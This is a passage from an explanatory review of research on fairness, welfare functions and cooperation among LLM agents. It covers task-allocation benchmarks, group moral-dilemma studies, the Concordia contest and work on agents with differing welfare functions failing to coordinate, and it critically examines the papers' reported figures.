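where n is the number of workers. If k of the twelve workers share all the tasks equally and the rest get none, the Gini coefficient is 1 − k/12 and the equality score is k/12. Giving everything to one worker therefore scores 0.08, and dividing everything among six scores 0.5. The 20 models scored between 0.415 and 0.637, about what they would have got by sharing the tasks equally among five to eight workers.

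To penalise mayors who pursue only one of the two, the researchers multiply equality by return to get the overall score.

### One table, several winners

The table shows seven of the models, with their ranks among all 20, and the four simple rules the researchers used for comparison. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| | Published score | Equality | Return | Equality × return |
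|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.13 (1st) | 0.594 (3rd) | 53.89 (11th) | 32.0 (2nd) |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.48 (3rd) | 0.637 (1st) | 47.61 (15th) | 30.3 (5th) |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 28.06 (4th) | 0.446 (15th) | 69.46 (1st) | 31.0 (4th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.98 (5th) | 0.490 (10th) | 68.93 (2nd) | 33.8 (1st) |
| Grok 4 | 22.20 (16th) | 0.619 (2nd) | 34.93 (20th) | 21.6 (18th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.20 (17th) | 0.438 (18th) | 61.27 (5th) | 26.8 (11th) |
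| GPT-5-High | 17.97 (20th) | 0.415 (20th) | 44.26 (19th) | 18.4 (20th) |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 | 37.3 |
| Rule: choose among the workers with the highest returns | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 | 30.5 |
| Rule: choose at random | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.6 |
| Rule: choose among the top six by return | 17.01 | 0.534 | 34.25 | 18.3 |

DeepSeek-V3-0324 comes first on the published score, Kimi-K2 on equality and Hunyuan-TurboS on return. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have the same published score, although Grok 4 spread the tasks widely for a poor return and Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly the opposite. Giving equality more weight by squaring it before multiplying it by return would put Kimi-K2 narrowly ahead of DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the printed figures.

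The simple rules do surprisingly well. Choosing at random would come sixth. Always choosing the worker with the fewest tasks beats every model, and so does always choosing the highest return, even though its equality score is only 0.25. The two one-sided rules that multiplication was supposed to penalise therefore take the first two places, while the rule meant as a compromise, choosing among the better half of the workers, comes last. That is odd, because this rule should produce a much higher return than choosing at random, and the paper doesn't explain it.

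The published scores for the models also don't equal the product of the printed columns. The paper does not state the averaging method, but the most likely explanation is that each published score is the average of the scores for the 63 individual sequences. Multiplying before averaging can give a different result from averaging first, as in the coin toss between the concerts, and it gives a lower one if return tended to be high where equality was low.

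The order of calculation may decide which model ranks first, since multiplying the columns would move Claude Sonnet 4 from fifth to first. Claude Sonnet 4 also leads in a second set of results for the ordinary prompt, given in an appendix, with 30.22 to DeepSeek-V3-0324's 30.04. The same appendix lists DeepSeek-V3.1's equality as 0.469, while the main table has 0.531. The leaderboard has no margins of error, and with discrepancies of this size, the order of the top five means very little.

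### Whether the models are utilitarian

The paper concludes that most of the models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation". Its figures don't support this well.

If a worker's welfare is the number of tasks it receives, as in the benchmark, then utilitarian welfare is the total number of tasks handed out, not the return. Every failure adds to that total, because the mayor can give the task to another worker, who also earns a commission. A utilitarian mayor who counted only the workers' welfare would therefore have a reason to hire incompetent ones. Calling the return "utilitarian" makes more sense if the town's benefit from correct answers also counts as welfare, but then the equality score leaves out part of that welfare.

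The models weren't especially good at getting a high return either. Hunyuan-TurboS achieved 57 per cent of the return-chasing rule's return, and GPT-5-High achieved 36 per cent. All 20 models divided the tasks less equally than random choice would have, so they clearly favoured some workers, but some models gained very little return by doing so. GPT-5-High's equality was about half that of random choice, and its return was only 31 per cent higher. The prompt also included an instruction for the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and the mayor received the Gini coefficient after each assignment. The models may have landed between the two extremes simply because they were trying to follow that instruction.

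Some of the inequality seems to come from misjudging the workers. At the start, the mayor sees each worker's results on standard tests. The researchers ranked workers by the number of tasks they received and measured how closely this ranking matched their rankings by test results and by actual returns, with a correlation of 1 meaning identical rankings. Grok 4's correlation was 0.88 for test results and only 0.26 for returns, while DeepSeek-V3-0324's correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. A mayor who assigns tasks by test results may be trying to be efficient and failing. This can't be the whole explanation for low scores, though, since GPT-5-High followed actual returns almost as closely as DeepSeek-V3-0324 did.

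The researchers also told nine models to explain their choices briefly, or in a single sentence, and concluded that models become more utilitarian when they think less. With the single-sentence limit, equality fell for eight of the nine, but return rose for only five, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rise was less than half a per cent. Hunyuan-TurboS became much less equal (0.446 to 0.262) while its return fell from 69 to 47, which looks like worse allocation in general. The limit didn't shorten o3's answers, which averaged 364 tokens without it and 365 with it.

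Changing the prompt had a larger effect. The researchers added a sentence to the instructions of the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked models. One version said that the mayor must be fair or risk dismissal, and another said that the mayor must be fair and would gain a stronger position by it. Both raised equality by an average of 0.08 and lowered return by 6 to 7 points. Two gentler appeals, to justice and to the team's shared culture, raised equality by only 0.02 to 0.03. The researchers infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments, but only the threat and the promise contained the words "You must be fair". They didn't test those words alone, so that instruction may have caused most of the effect.

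Under the threat, Claude Sonnet 4's equality rose from 0.48 to 0.70. That increase is about as large as the gap between the most and least equal of the 20 models under the ordinary prompt. A company that deploys one of these models could therefore change how the model divides work about as much by adding a sentence to the prompt as by switching models.

### Groups that approve of more harm

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, use "utilitarian" differently, to mean approving of harming one person to help more people. They gave six models a set of moral dilemmas and asked for ratings from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each model first answered alone. Then two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds, trying to reach a consensus, and then gave private ratings.

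After copies of a language model talked to one another, they rated direct harm as more acceptable. In dilemmas such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great after a discussion. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. All six models shifted in the same direction, though GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

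Approving of harm is only part of utilitarianism, which also requires equal concern for everybody. Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures the two separately. Agreement with harmful means rose significantly in groups for five of the six models. The paper's text reports that groups also became more impartial overall, but its printed figures for individual models show groups becoming less impartial for five of the six. Groups of one model, Llama 3.3, became more accepting of decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which utilitarianism rejects.

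Agreeableness might explain some of this. In one printed discussion, an enemy forces a parent to choose which of two children to hand over, and will take both if the parent refuses. The two copies started with ratings of 2 and 3, praised each other's points, and had both reached 5 by the fifth message. The shift might also come from the researchers' request for a consensus, or from the copies in groups writing and reading far more about each dilemma than a model that answered alone. A model that argued with itself for six rounds might have shifted too, but the experiment didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a developer that tests only single copies could miss the change.

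### Counting cooperators instead of welfare

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Concordia Contest scores agents without adding up welfare. The designers decide in advance which behaviour counts as cooperative in each scenario, then score an agent by the proportion of players who cooperate when it takes part. Smith and colleagues say this lets them avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's.

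In the scenarios, friends choose a pub, merchants haggle, workers consider a strike, villages negotiate an alliance, and contestants on a reality show play a series of small games. The agents from 25 teams all ran on the same model, Gemma 2, so the teams competed on the surrounding code, such as memory and planning. In some scenarios, copies of a team's agent made up most of the population, and in others the agent was in the minority among unfamiliar agents. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent.

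Smith and colleagues combined results across scenarios in several ways, including methods designed for elections, and the same three agents ranked highest each time. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold if the interests of the people within each scenario were combined differently.

Counting cooperators also leaves out how they divide the gains. If Ruth's and Karim's assistants meet at Bach, both have cooperated, and the same is true at Stravinsky, so both concerts would get the same score. The strike scenario also raises the question of whose welfare counts. The designers describe a successful strike as benefiting all because it raises wages, but the boss who pays those wages is also a character in the story. Comparing welfare would have forced them to decide how much his loss matters, whereas by labelling the strike as cooperation they could settle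 that question without discussing it.

### Newer models in large groups

The models used as mayors and moral reasoners date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies for three games and translated them into computer code, so simulating groups of up to 256 players took little compute. Half the strategies came from prompts asking for a collective attitude and half from prompts asking for a selfish one.

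In a public-goods game, the group doubles whatever its members contribute and shares it equally. In a second game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. In a third, members harvest a resource, such as a forest, that regrows more slowly if they take too much. Each game lasted 20 rounds.

Willis and colleagues measured group success by total payoff, a utilitarian measure of welfare, scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible total and 100 per cent the highest. In the disaster game, each member gets 2 if the group avoids disaster, plus 1 for not contributing. The total is highest when exactly half contribute. If the same half contribute every round, they end with 40 each and the others end with 60. If everyone takes turns, each person ends with 50. Both arrangements score 100 per cent, but maximin and Nash welfare would favour taking turns. In the harvesting game,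 the highest total requires everybody to show restraint for 19 rounds and then strip the forest in the last one, which is ideal only if the welfare of anyone who might need the forest afterwards doesn't count.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows where these populations ended up.

| | Group success, groups of 4 | Group success, groups of 64 | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 4 | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 64 |
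|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Large groups did much worse in all three games. Part of the reason, at least in the public-goods game, is that contributors lose more in larger groups. Someone who contributes 1 unit gets back 2 units divided by the number of members, so they lose half a unit in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. A fall in cooperation is therefore weak evidence that group size itself makes the models less cooperative.

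Which model did best also depended on the game and the group, so a single ranking of the three by how well they serve the group would hide these differences. Gemini did best in the public-goods game because its "selfish" strategies still cooperated fairly often before the last round. In the harvesting game, it did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 it reached only about half the possible welfare even when every strategy was collective. In the disaster game, Claude did best as the share of selfish strategies grew.

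Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk, not forecasts. Their players couldn't communicate, identify one another or rewrite their strategies during a game. To save money, the researchers had the models write those strategies with little reasoning effort. Assistants that can negotiate, or refuse to deal with a known free-rider, might do considerably better.

### Separating what a model tends to do from what it can do

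A mayor who divides work badly may not care about equality, or may want to be fair and efficient but lack the skill. Testing a model against separate standards of fairness can help distinguish these explanations. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compare models' answers with several such standards, including equitability (everyone values their own share equally), envy-freeness (nobody would rather have someone else's share) and maximin. If a model consistently met one standard and missed the others, we would learn more about its tendencies than we can from a combined score of 22.20.

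Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, go further and try to measure tendencies separately from abilities. They released test questions for 28 tendencies, including altruism, cooperativeness and competitiveness, on a scale from −3 to +3. Cooperativeness and competitiveness are separate because an agent can be high on both, as good team players often are. Each question has one answer that fits the stated goal, one that reveals the tendency, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. An agent can therefore fail by having too much or too little of a tendency. This suits altruism, which most principals would want in moderation.

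The battery is too new to show how altruistic any particular model is. One language model wrote the questions, and another judged which levels of the tendency would lead to the right answer. The judge's range matched the intended one exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions, and was within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. Romero and colleagues note that this check doesn't estimate any system's tendencies. Choosing an altruistic answer from a list is also much easier than giving something up in a long negotiation.

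Even a good measurement would apply to a model only under particular instructions. In the public-goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time when prompted to take a collective attitude and 8 per cent when prompted to take a selfish one, averaged over every possible history of a short four-player game. A principal who writes "get me the best deal" is giving an instruction close to the selfish prompt. To predict how Ruth's assistant will treat Karim, a tester would need to run it with Ruth's actual instructions and against assistants like Karim's.

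## What happens when separately trained agents hold different welfare functions

A company can test its assistant against copies of the same assistant, but after release it will deal with assistants from other companies. Stastny and colleagues argue that two developers can each choose a reasonable welfare function and still produce agents that fail to cooperate. Suppose Ruth's developer trains her assistant to maximize the sum of payoffs, while Karim's trains his to maximize inequality-averse welfare with a penalty rate of 0.5. In the concert game, Ruth's assistant buys a ticket for Bach, Karim's buys one for Stravinsky, and both people get 0. Both welfare functions are impartial, and both rank this outcome below the two people attending either concert together.

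This is a case of normative disagreement, which is disagreement over what principle to use when choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. It can happen even if both developers are generous. If they swap welfare functions, Ruth's assistant chooses Stravinsky for Karim's sake, Karim's chooses Bach to increase total welfare, and Ruth and Karim again end up at different concerts.

### Which games leave room for disagreement

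Normative disagreement arises in only some games that require coordination. In a pure coordination problem, two people might each get a payoff of 1 for choosing the same concert and nothing otherwise. They may choose different concerts, but neither cares which one they attend together, so they have no principle to dispute. In a symmetric bargaining problem, they do care which one, but a shared coin toss satisfies every impartial welfare function. In an asymmetric bargaining problem like Ruth and Karim's, impartial welfare functions can recommend different outcomes.

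Stastny and colleagues point out that research on cooperation had mostly used games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have one obvious cooperative outcome, so two agents willing to cooperate already agree on what cooperation means. In Bach or Stravinsky, a symmetric bargaining problem, two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. Without a shared coin toss to decide, agents from separate training runs can choose different concerts.

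### Four games and two training methods

The researchers tested their argument in four repeated games. Two have a single obvious way to cooperate:

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma.
- Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid. Each gets 1 for picking up any coin but loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of its colour, so both do best if each leaves the other's coins alone.

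The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems:

- The concert game, repeated.
- A new version of Coin Game with two kinds of coin. Both agents must step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, and one agent benefits more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. The sum is highest if the agents always take Cooperation coins, while a function that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged agent take a Disagreement coin from time to time.

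The experiments used two training methods. In the first, LOLA, an early form of opponent shaping, each agent takes into account how changes to its own policy will affect its partner's learning. The developer doesn't specify a welfare function for this method. The second method is a kind of tit-for-tat. It first trains a pair of cooperative policies on a chosen welfare function, then a separate policy for punishment. The agent cooperates until it detects that its partner has departed from the cooperative policy, punishes for a while, and then cooperates again.

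Self-play pairs an agent with its training partner, and cross-play pairs it with an agent from a separate training run. To compare the results across games, Stastny and colleagues needed a measure of success, but choosing one welfare function would have meant taking a side in the disagreement they were studying. They instead calculated, for each welfare function used in the experiment,

(welfare achieved − welfare when cooperation fails) / (highest possible welfare − welfare when cooperation fails),

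and kept the highest result. In the concert game, Bach scores 5/5 = 1 under the sum, Stravinsky scores 4/4 = 1 under the inequality-averse function, and missing each other scores 0 under both. Had they used only the sum, Stravinsky would have scored 0.8, as if the agents had partly failed. The drawback is that a perfect score doesn't reveal which agent gave way.

### How the agents did with unfamiliar partners

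In the two games with an obvious way to cooperate, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In the two bargaining problems, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents had no assigned welfare function, but they also did poorly in cross-play in the repeated concert game. Some pairs had settled on one concert in training and some on the other, so agents from different pairs failed to meet.

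A table in an appendix gives scores for the tit-for-tat agents in the new coin game. The last row and column are for agents that carry both welfare functions, a type of agent the researchers introduced as a remedy.

| | Second agent: sum | Second agent: inequality-averse | Second agent: both functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent: inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
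| First agent: both functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different functions scored 0.12 under one assignment of the functions and 0.92 when the functions were swapped. The rules of the game suggest why. If the disadvantaged agent has the inequality-averse function, it takes Disagreement coins as compensation, though its partner considers them off limits. If it has the sum function, it never claims those coins, so the conflict doesn't arise. If this explanation is right, agents clash when each has the function that favours its own principal, which is also the function that self-interested developers would choose.

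The coin game provides only weak evidence about what happens when agents' principles really differ, because most LOLA runs produced fairly equal payoffs and the researchers labelled the runs slightly closer to the highest total "utilitarian" afterwards. In the concert game, the researchers discarded tit-for-tat runs in which agents trained on the sum of payoffs learned to go to Stravinsky. This made the test of disagreement cleaner, but the discarded runs show that a developer who trains an agent on a welfare function can't count on getting an agent that follows it.

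### Mistaking fairness for cheating

The tit-for-tat agents checked for cheating by comparing a partner's reward with what the partner would have received from the cooperative action. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Cooperation coin gives Ruth's agent 3 and Karim's agent 1, while a Disagreement coin gives Karim's agent 2. Ruth's agent maximises the sum of both agents' rewards, so it expects both agents to take the Cooperation coin, which is worth 4 in total.

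Karim's agent is behind, and its inequality-averse welfare function subtracts 0.75 for each unit of the gap between the two agents. The Cooperation coin adds 4 to the total but widens the gap by 2, so it is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The Disagreement coin adds 2 and narrows the gap by 2, so it is worth 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and Karim's agent takes it. Ruth's agent sees that Karim's has received 2 instead of 1, treats this as cheating and starts to punish Karim's agent.

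In the original version of the algorithm, an agent punished its partner by playing selfishly for a while. Stastny and colleagues replaced this with a policy that minimises the partner's reward. In the coin game, an agent can do this by refusing to collect coins, which leaves both agents with nothing. The score of 0.12 is therefore probably due to the harsh punishment as well as the disagreement, and agents that retaliated more mildly might have lost much less.

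The repeated concert game has the opposite problem. An agent that goes to the wrong concert gains nothing by it, so its partner detects no cheating and doesn't punish. Since the agents have no way to respond except punishment, they keep going to different concerts.

### Agents that can switch welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. A norm here consists of the behaviour it requires, a rule for recognising departures from it, and a response to those departures. Their version gives each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions and works as follows:

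1. The agent picks one function from its set, at random or by preference, and plays accordingly.
2. If the partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the partner is merely following a different welfare function. If so, it draws again from its own set.
3. If the partner's behaviour looks like real cheating, the agent punishes it as before.

Suppose both assistants in the concert game can use either the sum or the inequality-averse function, and each chooses again at random whenever they fail to coordinate. Each pair of choices, including the first, has a 50 per cent chance of matching, so they miss only one concert on average before they match. With ten functions that each require a different outcome, they would miss nine on average. Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents with large sets of welfare functions should favour the ones their partners are likely to use.

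In a repeated concert game, two agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions had none in common. When two agents in the coin game held different welfare functions, replacing one of them with a norm-adaptive agent raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one was replaced.

The second step is difficult when a principle coincides with self-interest. In the concert game, Karim's payoff is never higher than Ruth's, so nobody could tell from this game alone whether his assistant follows maximin or just maximizes Karim's payoff. They would have to see it play in Ruth's position, where maximin would require it to give something up. In the experiments, every agent had full knowledge of its partner's rewards, which made this check easier.

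### Why stubbornness can pay

A norm-adaptive agent ends up using the welfare function of any partner that refuses to switch. If Ruth's assistant accepts either function and Karim's accepts only the inequality-averse one, they will go to Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and exploitability, because the flexibility that prevents breakdowns also lets a partner take advantage of the agent.

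The trade-off creates a game between the developers. Ignoring the few concerts that the assistants miss while they adjust, the average payoffs are as follows, with Ruth's first:

| | Karim's assistant accepts both functions | Karim's accepts only inequality-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's assistant accepts both functions | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Ruth's accepts only the sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Karim's assistant is flexible, Ruth's developer can raise Ruth's payoff from 3 to 4 by making her assistant stubborn. If Karim's is stubborn, Ruth gets 2 with a flexible assistant and 0 with a stubborn one. Karim's developer faces the same incentives. There are therefore two equilibria in which one assistant is stubborn and the other gives way. The developers disagree about which is better, so they have the same kind of bargaining problem that their assistants were supposed to solve. If neither developer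 can see the other's choice, there is also an equilibrium in which each makes its assistant stubborn a third of the time, so one pair in nine never meets.

More sophisticated flexibility can't solve this problem. Going to Stravinsky is an equilibrium, so Ruth can't get more than 2 by doing anything else while Karim's assistant keeps to its part. Giving way completely is already the best response to a stubborn partner, but an assistant that gives way to everyone rewards partners for being stubborn. The same reasoning applies if the assistants can talk to each other.

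Stastny and colleagues state a stronger limit: when the agents' welfare functions differ, each agent gets at most the lower of its payoffs under the two functions. Their argument supports this when each agent has the function that favours its own principal, but not when each has the function that favours the other's principal, because an equilibrium only limits what a party can gain by changing its own behaviour.

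They also prove that self-play tests can miss the danger entirely. Two agents might each follow a welfare function perfectly and punish any departure from it forever. If they have the same function, neither ever punishes the other, but if their functions differ, then under the conditions of the proof both eventually punish each other without end.

### Delegation games

Missing a concert over a point of principle is only one way for agents to fail their principals. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate the possible causes and measure each one. A delegation game has two sets of payoffs for every outcome, one for the agents and one for the people they act for. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road:

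| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car: autobahn | cars 3, 3; passengers 2, 3 | cars 6, 2; passengers 3, 3 |
| First car: beachfront | cars 2, 6; passengers 4, 6 | cars 0, 0; passengers 3, 0 |

Each car does better by taking the autobahn, whatever the other does, so both take it and get stuck in traffic. The passengers get a total of 5, when they could have had 10.

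Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. To compare them, the researchers shift both sets of payoffs to a common centre and scale them to the same size. The first car scores only 1/3, because its passenger likes the beachfront, and the second scores 5/6.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best response to what the others do.
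- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another. The two cars score 1/3.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible result the agents manage to close. The cars' payoffs add up to 6 at the equilibrium and 8 at best, so a collective capability of one half guarantees them at least 7 if neither makes individual mistakes.

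The main theorem limits the principals' loss, meaning how far their average payoff falls below the highest possible average. In words,

principals' loss ≤ misalignment + r × (agents' individual mistakes + gains from cooperation that the agents miss) + miscalibration.

The misalignment term adds up each agent's departure from its principal's preferences, with more weight where those preferences are strong. r converts the agents' units into the principals' units. If the agents' units convert at different rates, no single r is right for all of them, and the miscalibration term accounts for the difference.

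Miscalibration can cause a loss even if everything else is perfect. Suppose Karim's assistant has exactly his preferences but multiplies all his payoffs by 3, and the two assistants cooperate perfectly to maximise the sum of their own payoffs. As in the earlier rescaling example, they choose Stravinsky, although Bach has the higher total on Ruth's and Karim's own scales. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect alignment and capability guarantee only a Pareto-optimal outcome for the principals, and that adding equal conversion rates is enough to guarantee the highest total.

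Their theorem can't settle a normative disagreement, because it defines the principals' loss by their average payoff. They say their concepts don't depend heavily on this choice. That may be true of the four measures, but the choice determines what counts as a loss. For example, a utilitarian would count going to Stravinsky as a loss of 1 in total, while a supporter of maximin would count it as no loss.

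The measures help to show why adopting different welfare functions makes so little difference. With the scaling from the car example, two assistants in the concert game have a collective alignment of about 0.56 if they care only about their own principals. This rises only to about 0.59 if Ruth's assistant adopts the sum and Karim's adopts the minimum, but to 1 if both adopt the same function, measured on the same scale.

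Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes, varying one measure while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability. The theorem's limit was looser in larger games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from limited data, since judging capability requires knowing how well the agents could have done. A developer might therefore find out fairly easily that two assistants have different aims, but have more trouble finding out whether they can work around the difference.

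### Tests with language models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give language-model agents two rival impartial welfare functions and measure how well they cooperate. The evidence that such differences cause cooperation to break down comes from small neural networks in simple games. Language models can explain themselves and propose compromises, which might make such breakdowns rarer, but they might also argue more persuasively for the welfare functions their principals prefer.

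*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest test. It puts 15 models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six simple games, including the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. The models didn't know who their partners were, so the researchers could calculate cross-play results by pairing answers they had already collected. On average, models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 63 per cent of the time in self-play and 57 per cent in cross-play.

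The models that scored highest with copies of themselves dropped most when paired with other models. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 88 to 67 per cent, mainly because it cooperated in prisoner's dilemmas with partners that didn't. In the version of Bach or Stravinsky, cross-play was about 6 points better than self-play, because two copies of a model often both insisted on their own side's favourite. Self-play tests can therefore overstate or understate how well a model does with other models. But the same outcomes were best under the sum, the minimum and Nash welfare in 90 per cent of the scenarios, so the benchmark hardly tests disagreement between them.

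Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, study something closer to a dispute over principles. They had two language-model agents negotiate for three rounds over how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent consulted documents about an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawlsian justice. The other had no framework, or had instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. The first agent partly moderated the second one's bias, and the negotiated result could meet fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. This is encouraging, but it is easier to argue against racial bias than against another reasonable principle. Each agent also submitted its own final allocation, so disagreement carried no automatic penalty, unlike in the concert game.

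*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents' combined actions set a price that determined their payoffs. The agents held back for each other's benefit while their valuations were similar, but switched abruptly to selfish play when the gap between valuations grew large enough. This suggests that cooperation between language models may be least reliable in asymmetric games, where rival welfare functions disagree, although the experiment didn't involve such functions.

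### Whether shared standards would help

If all developers used the same welfare function, most of the losses in these experiments would probably disappear. In the coin game, two agents that both used the sum scored 0.82 in cross-play, and two that both used the inequality-averse function scored 0.95, while the worst mismatched pair scored 0.12. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) tested language-model players trained separately with the same objectives. With two rounds of communication, the fine-tuned players reached the desired outcomes in every game, even when their partners had no fine-tuning.

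A standard that agents maximise the sum of payoffs would also have to specify the payoff scale, who has standing, and what happens if there is a tie. If only Karim's developer multiplies his payoffs by 3, for instance, the two assistants will choose different concerts even though they use the same formula. Similarly, two assistants that use Nash welfare will both want to toss a coin, but they need to see the same result. Stastny and colleagues add that agents can also disagree about the facts, which a shared welfare function won't resolve.

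A mediator could coordinate the agents, for example by flipping a coin. When Cobben and colleagues told six models that a trusted third party had privately recommended an action to each side, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff rose by 31 percentage points. In an asymmetric game, however, someone still has to decide what the mediator should recommend.

Developers would also have to agree on the standard, and each has a reason to hold out for the function that favours its own customers. Agreement should be easier if each developer has customers on both sides of the negotiation. As in Harsanyi's thought experiment, someone who is in Ruth's position half the time and in Karim's the other half does best on average if everyone maximises the sum, so two developers with such customers could both accept it. A company that makes assistants only for landlords has no such reason to compromise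 with one that makes them only for tenants.

A more modest standard might be easier to accept because it would let developers keep their preferred welfare functions and add an agreed fallback. Agents in the concert experiments needed only one welfare function in common, so this would prevent permanent breakdowns as long as every assistant really used the fallback. However, a developer could technically comply by having its assistant try the fallback last, after most partners had already conceded.

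## Alternatives to maximising one welfare function

Even an agreed fallback requires developers to settle on one welfare function. Some researchers would rather avoid this, and propose acting only where all reasonable functions agree, keeping several functions at once, or building AI systems around norms, customs or fixed requirements. Ruth and Karim's two games test these proposals differently, because both diners can gain in the booking game but one of them has to give way in the concert game.

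### Acting only where welfare functions agree

People who dispute how much inequality matters can still agree on many comparisons. Economists look for such agreement with a test called generalised Lorenz dominance. To apply it, list people's welfare levels from lowest to highest and add them up from the bottom: the lowest level, then the lowest two together, and so on. One outcome dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. With two people, there are only two totals to compare:

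| Outcome | Lowest level | Both levels together |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| (4, 1) | 1 | 5 |

Moving one unit from the better-off person to the other turns (3, 1) into (2, 2). Any welfare function that is symmetric, increasing and strictly averse to inequality therefore ranks (2, 2) higher, so (2, 2) dominates (3, 1). The plain sum, which ignores inequality, is the same for both. But (2, 2) and (4, 1) remain unranked, because the sum is higher at (4, 1) and the minimum is higher at (2, 2).

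The method grew out of the Lorenz curve, which shows the share of total income held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on of a population. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) recount that economists had seen the curve mainly as a description of inequality, and were surprised that its rankings match those on which a whole class of welfare functions agrees. Bossert and Dutta (2018) credit Anthony Shorrocks and Nanak Kakwani with developing the generalised version in the 1980s, which can also compare distributions with different total incomes.

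An agent could discard every dominated option and refer the rest to its principals. In the booking game, it would discard (4, 1), the outcome in which only Ruth's assistant books everywhere, because (3, 3) dominates it. Pareto-optimality would not rule out this failure, and identifying it does not require anyone to decide exactly how much inequality matters.

The test needs a common scale because a symmetric function counts a point for Ruth the same as a point for Karim. If we multiply Karim's payoffs by 3, the outcome with one table each becomes (3, 9), and the outcome in which only his assistant books everywhere becomes (1, 12). The first has the higher minimum but the second has the higher total, so the test no longer ranks them.

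A welfare-maximiser will reply that the test gives no answer in the cases people dispute. In the concert game, it rules out only the outcomes where Ruth and Karim miss each other. Moore reports more encouraging results in *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure*. In two international sets of income data, generalised Lorenz dominance ranked about 82 to 84 per cent of pairs, and a stricter test that makes no assumption about inequality ranked 75 to 78 per cent. But some countries are much richer than others, which makes many of those comparisons easy. Agents that bargain over a fixed set of gains will probably meet a larger share of hard cases.

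The dominance test has a further problem in large groups, because an option can't dominate if it leaves the worst-off person even slightly lower. In the earlier example, one policy leaves 999 people at 50 and one at 10, and the other leaves all 1,000 at 10.1. Few people would choose the second policy, but the test can't rule it out, because the most extreme welfare function in the class ranks it higher and one such ranking is enough to prevent dominance.

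Designers could exclude the extreme functions. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) develops a dominance test for a narrower class of functions to compare societies by their inequality of opportunity. It proves that checking a single family of exponential functions is enough to establish agreement across the class. For example, suppose we add up 1 − e^(−θx) across people, where x is a person's welfare and a higher θ (theta) gives more priority to the worse-off. The policy that puts everyone at 10.1 wins only if θ is above about 69, so a limit of 10 would rule it out. The concerts would remain unranked, because Bach wins when θ is below about 0.48 and Stravinsky wins when it is higher. To settle the concerts, a designer would have to take a side by choosing a limit below 0.48 or a minimum above it.

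### Weighing several functions, or letting them vote

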